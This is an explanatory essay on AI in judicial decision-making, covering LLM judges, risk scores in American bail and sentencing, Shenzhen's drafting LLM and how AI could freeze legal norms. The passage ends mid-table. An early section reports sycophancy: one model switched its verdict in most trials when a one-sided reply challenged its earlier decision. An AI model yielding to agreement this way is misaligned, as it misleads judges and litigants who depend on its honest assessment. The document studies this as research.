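To measure this, Suttle and Lillis had four models write 1,200 arguments for the two sides of the 15 appeals. They then gave each AI judge one argument for each side, always by different authors. They assigned authors to sides at random, so every author should have won half the time if only the merits counted. The stronger author typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The best author beat the worst between 63 and more than 90 percent of the time.

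Some of this is legitimate. The weaker authors seemed to do slightly better when the researchers showed them the arguments from the real case, so the judges were probably responding to legal content as well as style. A low score isn't always good. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the hardest to persuade on average, but it changed its verdict in 58 percent of the trials when the researchers reversed the order, so it seems to have been unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one.

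The models behaved differently when they were given only one side's argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning switched to that side in 11 percent of trials. When the researchers also showed it its earlier decision and presented the argument as a reply, it switched in 55 percent. Suttle and Lillis connect this to sycophancy, LLMs' tendency to agree with users, which comes from training them to be helpful. A judge who argued with such a system in chambers might therefore win too easily. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely switched in either condition.

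### Small changes in wording

People rarely phrase a question to an LLM the same way twice. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein reexamined published examples of LLMs interpreting legal texts and found that small changes to the prompt, the settings or the model could reverse the answer, often changing which side would win. They call this the "reliability gap." When Chen asked a question about tomatoes, even adding "Red is the best color in the world" influenced the answers.

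Newer models seem to resist this better. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether 3,822 short texts supported a stereotyped conclusion about a person. They then added typos and slang and removed punctuation at a realistic rate. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, changed up to 12.3 percent of its judgments. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, changed about 2 percent, and Gemma 4 12B, from June 2026, changed between 0.7 and 1.8 percent.

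These were not legal questions, and the experiments on court cases used older models. The best systems of late 2026 may well be more consistent than the legal results suggest, but that may not hold for close cases, where the older models were least consistent.

Across the four models, the typos also turned neutral judgments into biased ones far more often than the reverse, so the errors were not random. If a court used such a system on badly typed statements, the errors could mostly go in one direction, and people who write less polished statements would be subject to more of them.

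### When different models agree

If two courts buy different systems, a defendant's result could depend on the supplier, just as it now depends on the judge. A study of contracts is somewhat reassuring. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a negotiated term and asked people and LLMs to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students barely did better, and practicing lawyers were right 59 percent of the time. LLMs were right 88 percent of the time, and differently trained models kept giving the same answer.

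Much of this agreement follows from the models' accuracy. If two models are each right 88 percent of the time, they must both be right, and so agree, at least 76 percent of the time. Two lawyers who are each right 59 percent of the time could both be right as little as 18 percent of the time. Models that agree because they read the contract correctly remove noise without adding bias.

The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal but right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen an unusual one, which was still better than any human group. But Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and only a third from the language of the contract. When a contract departs from normal practice, several models may all supply the normal term, and their agreement would make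 a wrong answer look well supported.

Agreement is also weaker between different models. Posner and Saran cite work by Jonathan Choi that found substantial disagreement between models on legal questions. In their own experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 disagreed in every run under Wyoming's rule, although the same company made both. A court that updated from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would have reversed its answer for every later litigant. The change would have been a correction, but the court could not have determined which model was right from the agreement between either model's runs.

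Chen suggests checking whether models agree. If many models give the same reading under many different prompts, as they do when asked whether a car is a vehicle, the text may have one ordinary meaning. If they disagree, a judge can take that as a warning that the question is open.

### One error in a thousand cases

A court that used one highly consistent model would also repeat that model's mistakes. If the model made every prison sentence a year too long, defendants in 1,000 cases would serve 1,000 extra years in total.

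Now suppose that 1,000 different judges decide one case each, and that their errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of one year. Many of the errors cancel out. The variance of their total error is 1,000 times the variance of one error, so the total has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32 years.

Real judges fall somewhere in between, because they share training, laws and colleagues. If the errors of any two judges had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 32 years to about 318. Judges can also repeat the same policy without a computer, as all those who applied the 100-to-1 cocaine ratio did.

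A shared error in an AI system can be large. The models that Hu and colleagues tested missed the real sentences by an average of more than five years, or 219 percent. A sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100 percent, so errors this large must come largely from sentences that were too long. A court that adopted one of these models would immediately have become much harsher, though the real sentences weren't necessarily right.

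Both results are unfair to individual defendants. The mean squared error is 1 in both examples, entirely from bias with the model and entirely from noise with the judges. The model gives every defendant an extra year. If the judges' errors follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of defendants serve over a year too long and another 16 percent serve over a year too little. These errors cancel out across the whole court, but that doesn't help the defendants who serve too long.

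The lawyer for the defendant with the harsh judge can at least appeal by citing the shorter sentences other judges give for the same crime. When one model decides every case, there are no shorter sentences to cite, so the lawyer has to argue that the whole sentencing scale is wrong. But if that argument succeeds, a single correction can fix the next thousand cases.

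## What happens when courts give judges consistency tools?

American courts that use risk scores and Chinese courts that use LLMs both leave the final decision to a judge. One model's mistake would therefore affect a thousand defendants only if judges adopted its answer every time. How much these tools reduce noise also depends on how judges use the advice.

The possible gains are large, at least in simulations. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on bail cases and simulated replacing the judges with it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores, reports that the model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. Even a model that only imitated the judges did better at reducing crime than they did, probably because it weighed the recorded facts as judges usually do, but without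 their moods and distractions.

### How a score reaches the judge

Kentucky has scored arrested people since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how the system worked between 2011 and 2013. A court officer interviewed the arrested person and went through a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had missed court before or had a verified local address. Each answer could add points, and a total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of the person's arrival at the jail, the officer phoned a judge and described the person and the alleged crime. The judge might hear the risk level, but not the points, and decided within minutes whether to require money for release.

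In June 2011, a new law made the risk level a compulsory part of the call. It also recommended that judges not require money from people at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" was enough.

Setting the cut-off for the recommendation meant deciding how much risk the public should accept. About 90 percent of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that to match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend leniency only below 4 points, not below 14. The legislature was therefore asking judges to be much more lenient as well as more consistent.

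### Kentucky's judges drift back

Many judges complied at first. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Megan Stevenson, the law professor who measured this, told The Intercept (2020).

The effect on release was even smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent, then fell below its old level within a couple of years. Presumably some of the defendants whom judges stopped requiring to post money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

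Judges also responded very differently to the same recommendation. Some almost never released low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others released more than 70 percent of them that way. The median judge did so for 37 percent. Some of this spread may reflect different kinds of cases in different counties. Stevenson and Doleac give no matching figures for the years before 2011, so we can't tell from their data whether the judges' release rates had moved closer together.

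Albright tested whether the recommendation had any effect beyond the information in the score. Using data on about 131,000 cases, Albright reconstructed the points that judges never heard. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. The two also had different labels, "moderate" and "high", which could affect a judge even without a recommendation. Albright therefore measured the gap between the two groups' rates of release without money bail before the law changed and subtracted it from the gap afterward. Some judges had not used the risk levels until the law made officers mention them. After allowing for this, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off.

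In a second test, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low risk, but leniency toward them still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can shift the blame to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime.

### How the same advice can push judges apart

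If every judge moved the same fraction of the way toward a recommendation, their differences would shrink by that fraction, but the differences can grow if only some judges move. In this invented example, the state recommends release without money bail for every low-risk defendant. The table shows how often two judges grant it.

| | Before the advice | Both move a quarter of the way | Only Judge X moves, halfway |
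|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Judge Y | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Gap | 20 points | 15 points | 50 points |

The risk score and the advice based on it are the same in the last two columns. The gap grows in the last column because only the judge who was already more lenient follows the advice.

This can also widen a racial gap. Suppose each judge sees 100 low-risk defendants, with 80 white and 20 Black defendants in X's county and the reverse in Y's. Before the advice, 36 percent of the white defendants and 24 percent of the Black defendants avoid money bail. If only Judge X responds to the advice, the figures become 60 and 30 percent, so the gap grows from 12 points to 30, even if neither judge considers race.

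Something similar happened in Kentucky. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

### Virginia and the young offender

In 2002, Virginia adopted a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended prison or jail. The state recommended that judges give the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders a milder sentence, such as probation or a shorter jail term.

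The scores did affect sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just above and below the cut-off for diversion. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended. The strictest judges diverted about 20 percent and the most lenient almost 70 percent.

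Overall incarceration did not fall, because harsher sentences for people with high scores offset milder ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac also did not find solid evidence that fewer people reoffended. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that youth counted against defendants in the score, because young people reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. Judges A and D did so with the 19-year-old robber. If Virginia's judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4.

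Some of these overrides had a good reason. The designers had built the tool to predict crime, while the judges were also considering how much a young person was to blame. Other overrides were harder to justify, since judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score. Forcing judges to follow the tool would have removed both this difference in treatment and the leniency toward the young.

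Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders that could be used only to authorize longer sentences for people at high risk, but sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political attacks for being lenient, which fits Albright's explanation of what happened in Kentucky.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Kentucky and Virginia introduced their tools statewide, so researchers had to estimate what judges would have done without them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether the judge saw the score in each case. The random assignment ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

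The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime and commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the three scores with local considerations to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge could ignore the recommendation. According to Kosuke Imai and colleagues' first paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge also always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defense about the person's job and family.

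*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data on 1,891 cases. The table compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, which the researchers computed even when the judge didn't see them.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
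| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the score removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements with it. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the score followed it 70 percent of the time, but that is the figure for judges who did not see it.)

It is harder to measure whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose 70 of every 100 people would have behaved well if released this way. If judges without the score release 55 of those 70 on a signature and judges with the score release 60, the number wrongly required to post money falls from 15 to 10. The researchers can't observe the 70, but it should be about the same in both groups, so they can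 calculate the improvement of 5 by subtracting 55 from 60. They can directly count the opposite mistake, releasing someone who then misbehaves.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. Following the score alone would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. An LLM deciding alone also did worse, but the models available in 2024 are a poor guide to what LLMs can do in late 2026.

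The trial didn't test whether judges agreed more with each other. They probably did if more of them followed the same formula, but accuracy didn't improve.

### Good and bad overrides

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite an earlier analysis of 22 studies that found somewhat lower incarceration where courts used such tools. With its odds ratio of 0.63, an incarceration rate of 50 percent would fall substantially, to about 39 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so this is weaker evidence than the Wisconsin trial.

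Frequent overrides are a large part of the reason. *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, where Houston's magistrates showed such different habits, overrode up to 66 percent of recommendations to release people. An override can be right, because a checklist leaves out most of what a judge learns about a case.

Some judges seem to know when to override an algorithm. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misbehavior. A court could use such findings to tell judges which of their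 overrides tend to fail, instead of demanding that they follow the algorithm.

Researchers usually can't see all the information a judge has, so they struggle to tell a judge's good reasons from whims. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a newer randomized trial in Utah that largely avoids this problem. The judges made the first bail decision from an online file, without a live hearing, and the researchers could see everything the judges saw.

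Politics also matters. In most American states, trial judges have to win elections, and voters are more likely to notice a released defendant who commits a crime than a harmless one who stays in jail. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state adopted a risk score as part of a larger bail reform. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governors appoint its judges and that two consecutive governors had championed the reform.

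### Similar judgments in similar cases

China's courts have made consistency an official aim, under the slogan "similar judgments in similar cases." Since 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar past cases in certain situations, such as when the law provides no clear rule. If the search finds a "guiding case", which the Court has selected as a model, the judge should follow it unless a newer law or guiding case conflicts with it. Other past cases carry less weight. A national database of selected cases opened in 2024, and judges are expected to consult it. Some courts also have software that compares a judge's draft sentence with those in similar cases and warns the judge if the draft is far outside the usual range.

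This kind of warning is harder to dismiss than a risk level given over the phone, especially if the judge's superiors see it too. It also comes after the judge has reached a view, so it can catch a mistake without suggesting an answer in advance. But the software measures only how far a sentence is from past ones, so it would give the same warning to a judge who misread the file and to one who had a good new argument.

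The Shenzhen courts have gone further and built an LLM into judges' daily work. *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an article from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that the system assisted in more than 600,000 cases between its launch in June 2024 and June 2026. China's Supreme People's Court has since added it to the national case-handling platform, and 23 courts are trying it out before a general launch.

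The city's intermediate court assigned eleven judges to work on the project full time with an AI company. They further trained an existing Chinese LLM on laws, judgments and legal scholarship. The system summarizes the facts of a case, identifies what the parties disagree about and suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing. Its main function is to draft the reasoning of the judgment. After the judge reaches a preliminary decision, the LLM writes reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft.

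The order of these steps limits how much the system can reduce noise. If two judges reach opposite decisions on the same facts, the system can give each a well-written argument for their own side. The summaries and suggested questions are more promising. One senior judge said he could write down every detail of a complicated company case and still overlook some, whereas the AI doesn't forget. If two judges disagree because one of them missed a document, a good summary could bring their decisions closer.

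Judges alone are responsible for the result, and they are answerable for the quality of their cases for life. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinion on AI, the technology may not decide cases in a judge's place, however advanced it becomes, and its output is only for reference. An American judge who follows a risk score may be able to share the blame with the people who designed it, but a Shenzhen judge who follows the software officially bears all of it.

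The 600,000 cases show how widely Shenzhen's judges use the system, but not whether their decisions have become more alike. Outside researchers could check this by comparing judgments in similar cases, but only if the courts publish them. 第一财经 reports that the number of judgments Chinese courts put online fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to about 5 million in 2023, then recovered to nearly 11 million in 2025. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has studied the Shenzhen system since its early days, wants the courts to publish all their judgments.

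### Ignored advice and advice followed too readily

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the American evidence should ease fears of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia they relied on them less over time. When judges ignore a tool, its errors do little harm, but most of the noise in their decisions remains.

Even when a tool has little influence on average, its mistakes can sway judges who often reject its correct advice. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that guidelines recommended. Albright reports that these errors affected the sentences people received.

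Fear of blame could make harsh advice harder for judges to reject than lenient advice. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics noted that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. But Dane County judges rejected 48 percent of the cash bail recommendations they saw and only 11 percent of the recommendations for release on a signature, so fear of blame evidently didn't control most of their decisions.

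In Shenzhen, the danger is that judges will too readily accept arguments for what they already believe, which Liu calls an "echo of bias." Judges who have to write the reasons themselves may discover halfway through that the reasons don't work, but they may never notice if they receive a polished draft. The draft could also make a weak decision harder for an appeals court to spot. Liu stresses that there isn't yet enough evidence for this worry. The courts could test it by withholding the draft in randomly chosen cases, as the researchers in Dane County did with the score, and comparing how often judges change their preliminary decision with and without it.

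## How could AI freeze a norm?

An AI tool that judges mostly ignore can't do much to freeze a norm. As judges come to rely on one, it could freeze a norm in several ways, though there is still little evidence that this happens in real courts. Courts were not very flexible before AI either, so AI's effect has to be measured against that baseline.

### How often courts break with precedent

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Common Law Ages*, analyzed 3,976,542 American court opinions from 1800 to 2000 and used citations to measure how far each one broke with earlier cases. When a decision makes a new start, later judges tend to cite it alone. When it merely applies older cases, later judges keep citing those too. The "disruption index" compares the two:

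D = (later cases citing only the decision − later cases citing both it and its predecessors) / all later cases citing either

Suppose 100 later cases cite a decision, the earlier cases it relied on, or both. If 50 cite only the decision, 20 cite both and 30 cite only the earlier cases, the index is (50 − 20)/100, or 0.3. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which allowed racial segregation in 1896, scores 0.03, while *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ruled against it in public schools in 1954, scores 0.33.

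Decisions like *Brown* became rarer. The average score fell steeply in the nineteenth century, leveled off in the twentieth, and was only about 0.1 in 1954.

Lee and colleagues suggest two causes. The number of precedents grew much faster than the population (each doubling of the population came with about 3.3 times as many cases), and judges who have more precedents to reconcile may find it harder to break with them. Judges may also rule more cautiously when the Supreme Court is ideologically divided, because they can't tell how it will treat a bold ruling. The evidence for the first cause is mixed. Over the two centuries, decisions were less disruptive where more cases had accumulated, but between 1937 and 2000 that relationship was close to zero, while the relationship between disruptiveness and the Supreme Court's divisions was statistically significant.

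The index measures citations, so it can't show how the content of the law changed, and it misses changes made by legislatures, such as the 18-to-1 cocaine ratio. Early American courts had few American precedents to cite, which could have raised their scores, but the decline remained when the researchers tried other versions of the index. Some of the decline may be harmless if courts had already settled many questions well.

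### Learning from old decisions

One new ruling barely changes a model trained on many old ones. Suppose 500 decisions have treated a garage as part of the home, and the highest court then rules that it isn't. Every lower court has to follow the new ruling. But a model that had learned only how often each answer appears would still treat the garage as part of the home. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) quotes the researcher Reuben Binns on this difference. In machine learning, Binns writes, new data "adds to, but does not overrule the model globally."

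AI can also freeze norms that no court ever stated. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) gives the example of an Amazon program for screening job applicants, which learned to penalize women because its training data showed who had traditionally succeeded at the company.

Developers can reduce the problem by giving recent decisions more weight and deleting those that a court has overruled. Knowing what to delete is easy when a court announces that it is changing the law, but harder when judges change it gradually. They may distinguish an old case again and again until it rarely applies, without any single decision overruling it.

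LLMs weaken this argument further because they can read a new precedent without retraining, and precedent did affect GPT-4o's decisions in Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment. Tests on amended law could show whether LLMs reliably apply a new rule when their training data is full of the old one. But even a system that passed these tests would only be good at following changes that somebody else had made, and if it applied every precedent faithfully, it would apply the bad ones too.

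Markou thinks machine learning can't make such changes itself. In earlier work, he and Simon Deakin distinguished two things courts do. They correct errors by checking new rulings against old ones, which machine learning can imitate. They also stretch old rules to cover new situations, and sometimes change a rule while applying it. Markou holds that models that predict outcomes from past data can't do this. That seems right for a model that only outputs a probability of winning, but it is less clear for LLMs, which can write new arguments for either side.

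### Rules in code

Crootof's main worry is that putting a rule into software gives it "a new kind of permanency", which she calls technological-legal lock-in. Once officials translate the rule into code, other software, contracts and office routines come to depend on it. Changing the rule then takes programmers and a budget as well as a decision, and groups that benefit from the old version can lobby against the change. Crootof imagines a "technological deep state" that resists a new government's policies.

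Something like this happened in Arizona after the state passed a law in June 2019 that let some people convicted of nonviolent crimes earn earlier release by completing programs in prison. The prison department's software couldn't identify who qualified for the programs or calculate the new release dates, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Hundreds of Arizona Inmates Imprisoned Past Their Release Dates According to Whistleblowers*. StateScoop's *Software glitch keeps Arizona inmates eligible for release behind bars* reports that hundreds of people stayed in prison too long, although officials had known about the fault for more than a year. One whistleblower recalled hearing that the department had spent too much money on the software to go back.

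The legislature had changed the norm, but in practice prisoners were still subject to the old one. The software used no machine learning.

Crootof argues that letting a judge or official override the software may not stop it from freezing a norm, because designers usually intend overrides for rare cases. When public opinion shifts, the software's ordinary results become unfair, and correcting them would mean overriding it nearly every time. She compares this to the difference between crack and powder cocaine sentences, which was unfair in typical cases. She also suspects that people who work with a program for years stop noticing its rules and come to see them as the only way to do things.

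But code can change promptly when people plan for it. Tax software gets new rates every year because everyone expects the rates to change and somebody is paid to update them. The Arizona prisoners needed a department that had planned for the law in the same way. Crootof therefore wants required updates, planned replacement dates and money set aside for both.

She also accepts that a society may want to make some norms hard to change, as constitutions deliberately do. She objects that software companies, or the legislature in office at the time, may do this without a public decision that the norm deserves such protection.

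### When rulings become training data

Judges' rulings are training data for LLMs, and LLMs are starting to help write rulings. If a judge publishes a draft from an LLM, developers may train the next LLM on it, and the next judge then gets a similar draft. *AI Cannibalism and the Law* (2024) warns that this loop could stifle the development of law. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the loop could strengthen a bias. If current LLMs lean against consumers, for example, the next ones could lean further.

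The loop slows change. Suppose a system recommends 8 years for a crime, but judges have come to think that 4 is right. They still accept the recommendation in 80 percent of cases and give 4 years in the rest. Developers then retrain the system to recommend the average of the latest sentences, which is 7.2 years.

| | Recommended sentence |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 8 years |
| After one retraining | 7.2 years |
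| After two | 6.56 years |
| After three | 6.05 years |

If the judges had ignored the system, one retraining would have lowered its recommendation to 4 years. But because its recommendations influence the sentences it is retrained on, the recommendation is still about 2 years too high after three retrainings. If the judges accepted every recommendation, it would stay at 8 years however often the developers retrained the system, because the new data would not reflect the judges' change of mind.

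A better-known danger of training on AI output is "model collapse". Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* describes Ilia Shumailov and colleagues' argument that small errors add up when models learn from their own output, so their answers move further and further from the original data. Unlike freezing, this could make a court system drift toward rules that no judge had ever chosen.

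The feedback loop is still small in American federal courts. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that only 1.8 percent of surveyed judges said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports 112 responses from a sample of 502, so 1.8 percent is about two judges. Judges may not always know when their staff use AI, though. PYMNTS reports that two judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors.

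The loop could be much larger in Shenzhen, but it would mainly recycle the LLM's reasoning, because judges there reach a preliminary decision before the LLM drafts their reasons. Courts could also label the drafts so that developers could leave them out of the training data.

### Appeals that nobody brings

Higher courts make a disproportionate share of breaks with precedent. Lee and colleagues found that US Supreme Court decisions were on average more than three times as disruptive as those of the lower federal courts. An AI system used only in lower courts would therefore not affect the main source of such breaks, as long as cases still reached the higher courts.

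Markou argues that fewer disputes might reach court if people can look up a prediction of the ruling, because they will act on the prediction instead. A lawyer whose software puts an appeal's chance of success at 3 percent will probably advise against it. This may be good advice for the client, but a court can change the law only if somebody brings the case.

Suppose each appeal against the garage rule has an actual 3 percent chance of overturning it, regardless of how earlier appeals ended. Changing the rule would then take about 33 appeals on average. At 20 appeals a year, that is less than two years, but if predictions discourage all but two appeals a year, it is about 17. Meanwhile, the unbroken run of decisions applying the rule could make the next prediction even more discouraging.

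AI might also make dissents rarer. If three judges on a panel read the same AI-written summary and draft opinion, the one who would have dissented may never notice the weak point in the reasoning. Later lawyers would then lose an argument that the dissent could have given them.

Markou bases this argument on a theory of how legal systems reproduce themselves, not on counts of appeals. Lawyers estimated their clients' chances long before AI. A campaign group that wants to change the law may sue anyway, because a one-in-33 chance of winning is worth more to it than to an ordinary client. And a good prediction tool could encourage some appeals by showing which precedents higher courts have begun to doubt.

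### Choices made before the hearing

Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits. Some had to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. For the same driving, the programs that followed the letter issued 498 tickets on average, and those that followed the intent issued 1.5. The programs that followed the letter also differed enormously from one another. The programmers had to decide, for example, how much sensor error to allow for and whether several moments above the limit counted as one violation or many.

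A driver who contests a speeding ticket can dispute how fast the car was going, but will find it much harder to argue that the programmers should have allowed for a larger sensor error. Markou thinks the same is true of legal AI in general. When software takes over a decision, discretion moves to the people who choose which facts the system considers, where the cut-offs lie, which past cases it learns from and how it treats exceptions. An official who decides whether someone gets a welfare benefit then asks only whether the person fits a category, and the hearing has no natural place for asking whether the category is the right one. Markou uses the term "engineered autopoiesis" for a legal system that goes on producing decisions and reasons in the usual vocabulary while such choices, made elsewhere, settle much of the outcome.

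An AI system that applies a numerical cut-off in place of a word like "reasonable" could freeze a norm without anyone defending it. A lawyer can ask a court to reinterpret "reasonable" but not a cut-off of 14 points, and the people who set the cut-off may never have to explain it in public.

Markou argues against *The Legal Singularity* (2023), in which Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie look forward to a legal order that can answer practically any legal question instantly and justly. They see uncertainty as a major source of injustice, because powerful people can exploit it and others can't afford the advice they need. Markou accepts that these harms are real, but replies that uncertainty also allows legal categories to adapt, and that ordinary people have even less access to the contracts and technical meetings that shape a computer system than to courts.

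Markou's own examples show that courts can sometimes examine these choices. In *State v. Loomis*, a defendant challenged the use of a risk score called COMPAS in his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the score's use, but it had to answer the challenge, and its decision attracted a large critical literature. Markou takes this as evidence that courts remain partly open to such arguments.

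Human discretion can be just as hard to contest, as with Judge B's unwritten policy on youth. Anyone can challenge a published cut-off, and Kentucky's leniency policy was in a statute, where voters could find it. The danger seems greatest when the choices are secret, for example because a company protects them as trade secrets, or when no court or agency is responsible for hearing complaints about them.

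### One change for every court

The opposite view is that AI could make norms easier to change, because one correction to a central system reaches every court. Crootof mentions law professor Eugene Volokh's proposal to replace AI judges every three years to keep up with changing attitudes to legal values. Human judges usually serve much longer.

Updating the software can take a day, but somebody first has to decide what the new system should do differently. That decision can take decades, as it did with crack cocaine sentencing. A central update also spreads a bad change as fast as a good one.

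### Would cheaper lawsuits change the law faster?

*Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) predicts faster change for a different reason. Courts change precedents when people bring them cases, and AI makes cases cheaper to bring. The effect depends on why people settle.

Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and thinks she has a 65 percent chance of winning, while the defendant thinks her chance is 45 percent. A trial would cost each side $15,000. The plaintiff expects to end up with $50,000 from a trial ($65,000 less $15,000) and won't settle for less. The defendant expects to lose $60,000 ($45,000 plus $15,000) and won't pay more, so any settlement between those amounts suits both. If AI cuts the cost of a trial to $5,000 each, the plaintiff wants at least $60,000 and the defendant will pay at most $50,000, so they go to court.

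Thompson expects the clearest effect in tort law, which covers accidents and other wrongs between people who often have no contract with each other. He thinks courts might adapt to driverless cars in a decade or less, whereas they took several decades to adapt to railroads. Where people do sign contracts, AI also helps lawyers write more complete ones, which prevents some disputes, so the law there could change faster or slower.

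More people are already going to court without a lawyer. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a study of 4.5 million federal civil lawsuits in which the number filed without a lawyer nearly doubled after ChatGPT became popular. About one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text. According to AI Directory's *AI tools driving more self represented court cases US* (2026), the share of cases without a lawyer was steady at around 11 percent from 2005 to 2023 and has since risen to 17 percent. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI is part of the cause.

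These lawsuits are less certain to change the law, because most will probably end in a trial court, where few precedents change. Thompson himself notes that overloaded courts may raise their fees or limit who can sue. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, also expects a litigation boom and warns that courts have coped with such pressure in the past by shrinking people's rights. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that lawsuits may not get cheaper overall, because when both sides have better tools, each has to do more work to get the same result.

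Prediction tools could also undo part of the effect, because cheaper litigation produces more trials only when the two sides disagree about the likely result. If both sides in the example consult the same software and believe its estimate of 55 percent, the plaintiff will accept as little as $50,000 and the defendant will pay up to $60,000, so they will settle even though the trial is cheaper.

The history of American courts doesn't settle whether accumulating cases slow change in the law. Lee and colleagues found that the average decision became less disruptive as cases accumulated, at least over the full two centuries they studied. But if the number of decisions triples and each is half as disruptive, the law as a whole may still change faster.

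### Google DeepMind's model of changing values

AI could slow changes in people's beliefs as well as in legal norms. The extreme case is value lock-in, a lasting state in which a society's present values are very hard to revise. The philosopher William MacAskill discussed the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how lock-in might begin.

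The model describes people with personal AI assistants. Each person holds some values, and the assistant has its own picture of them, learned from past conversations. Changing conditions also mean that some values would serve the person best at any given time. The simplest version has four quantities:

- v is how far the best values move in each time step.
- w is how strongly experience pulls people toward the best values.
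- α (alpha) is how strongly the assistant pulls people toward its picture of their values.
- λ (lambda) is how quickly the assistant updates that picture.

When the best values move at a steady speed, everything eventually moves at that speed, with people trailing behind the best values and assistants trailing behind people. The assistant closes a fraction λ of its distance from the person in each step. To keep pace it has to move v, so it must be v/λ behind. It therefore pulls the person back by α times v/λ. To keep moving at v despite this pull, the person needs a forward pull of v + αv/λ from experience. That pull is w times the person's distance from the best values, so

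lag = (α + λ)v / (λw)

The model's default values are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002.

| | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
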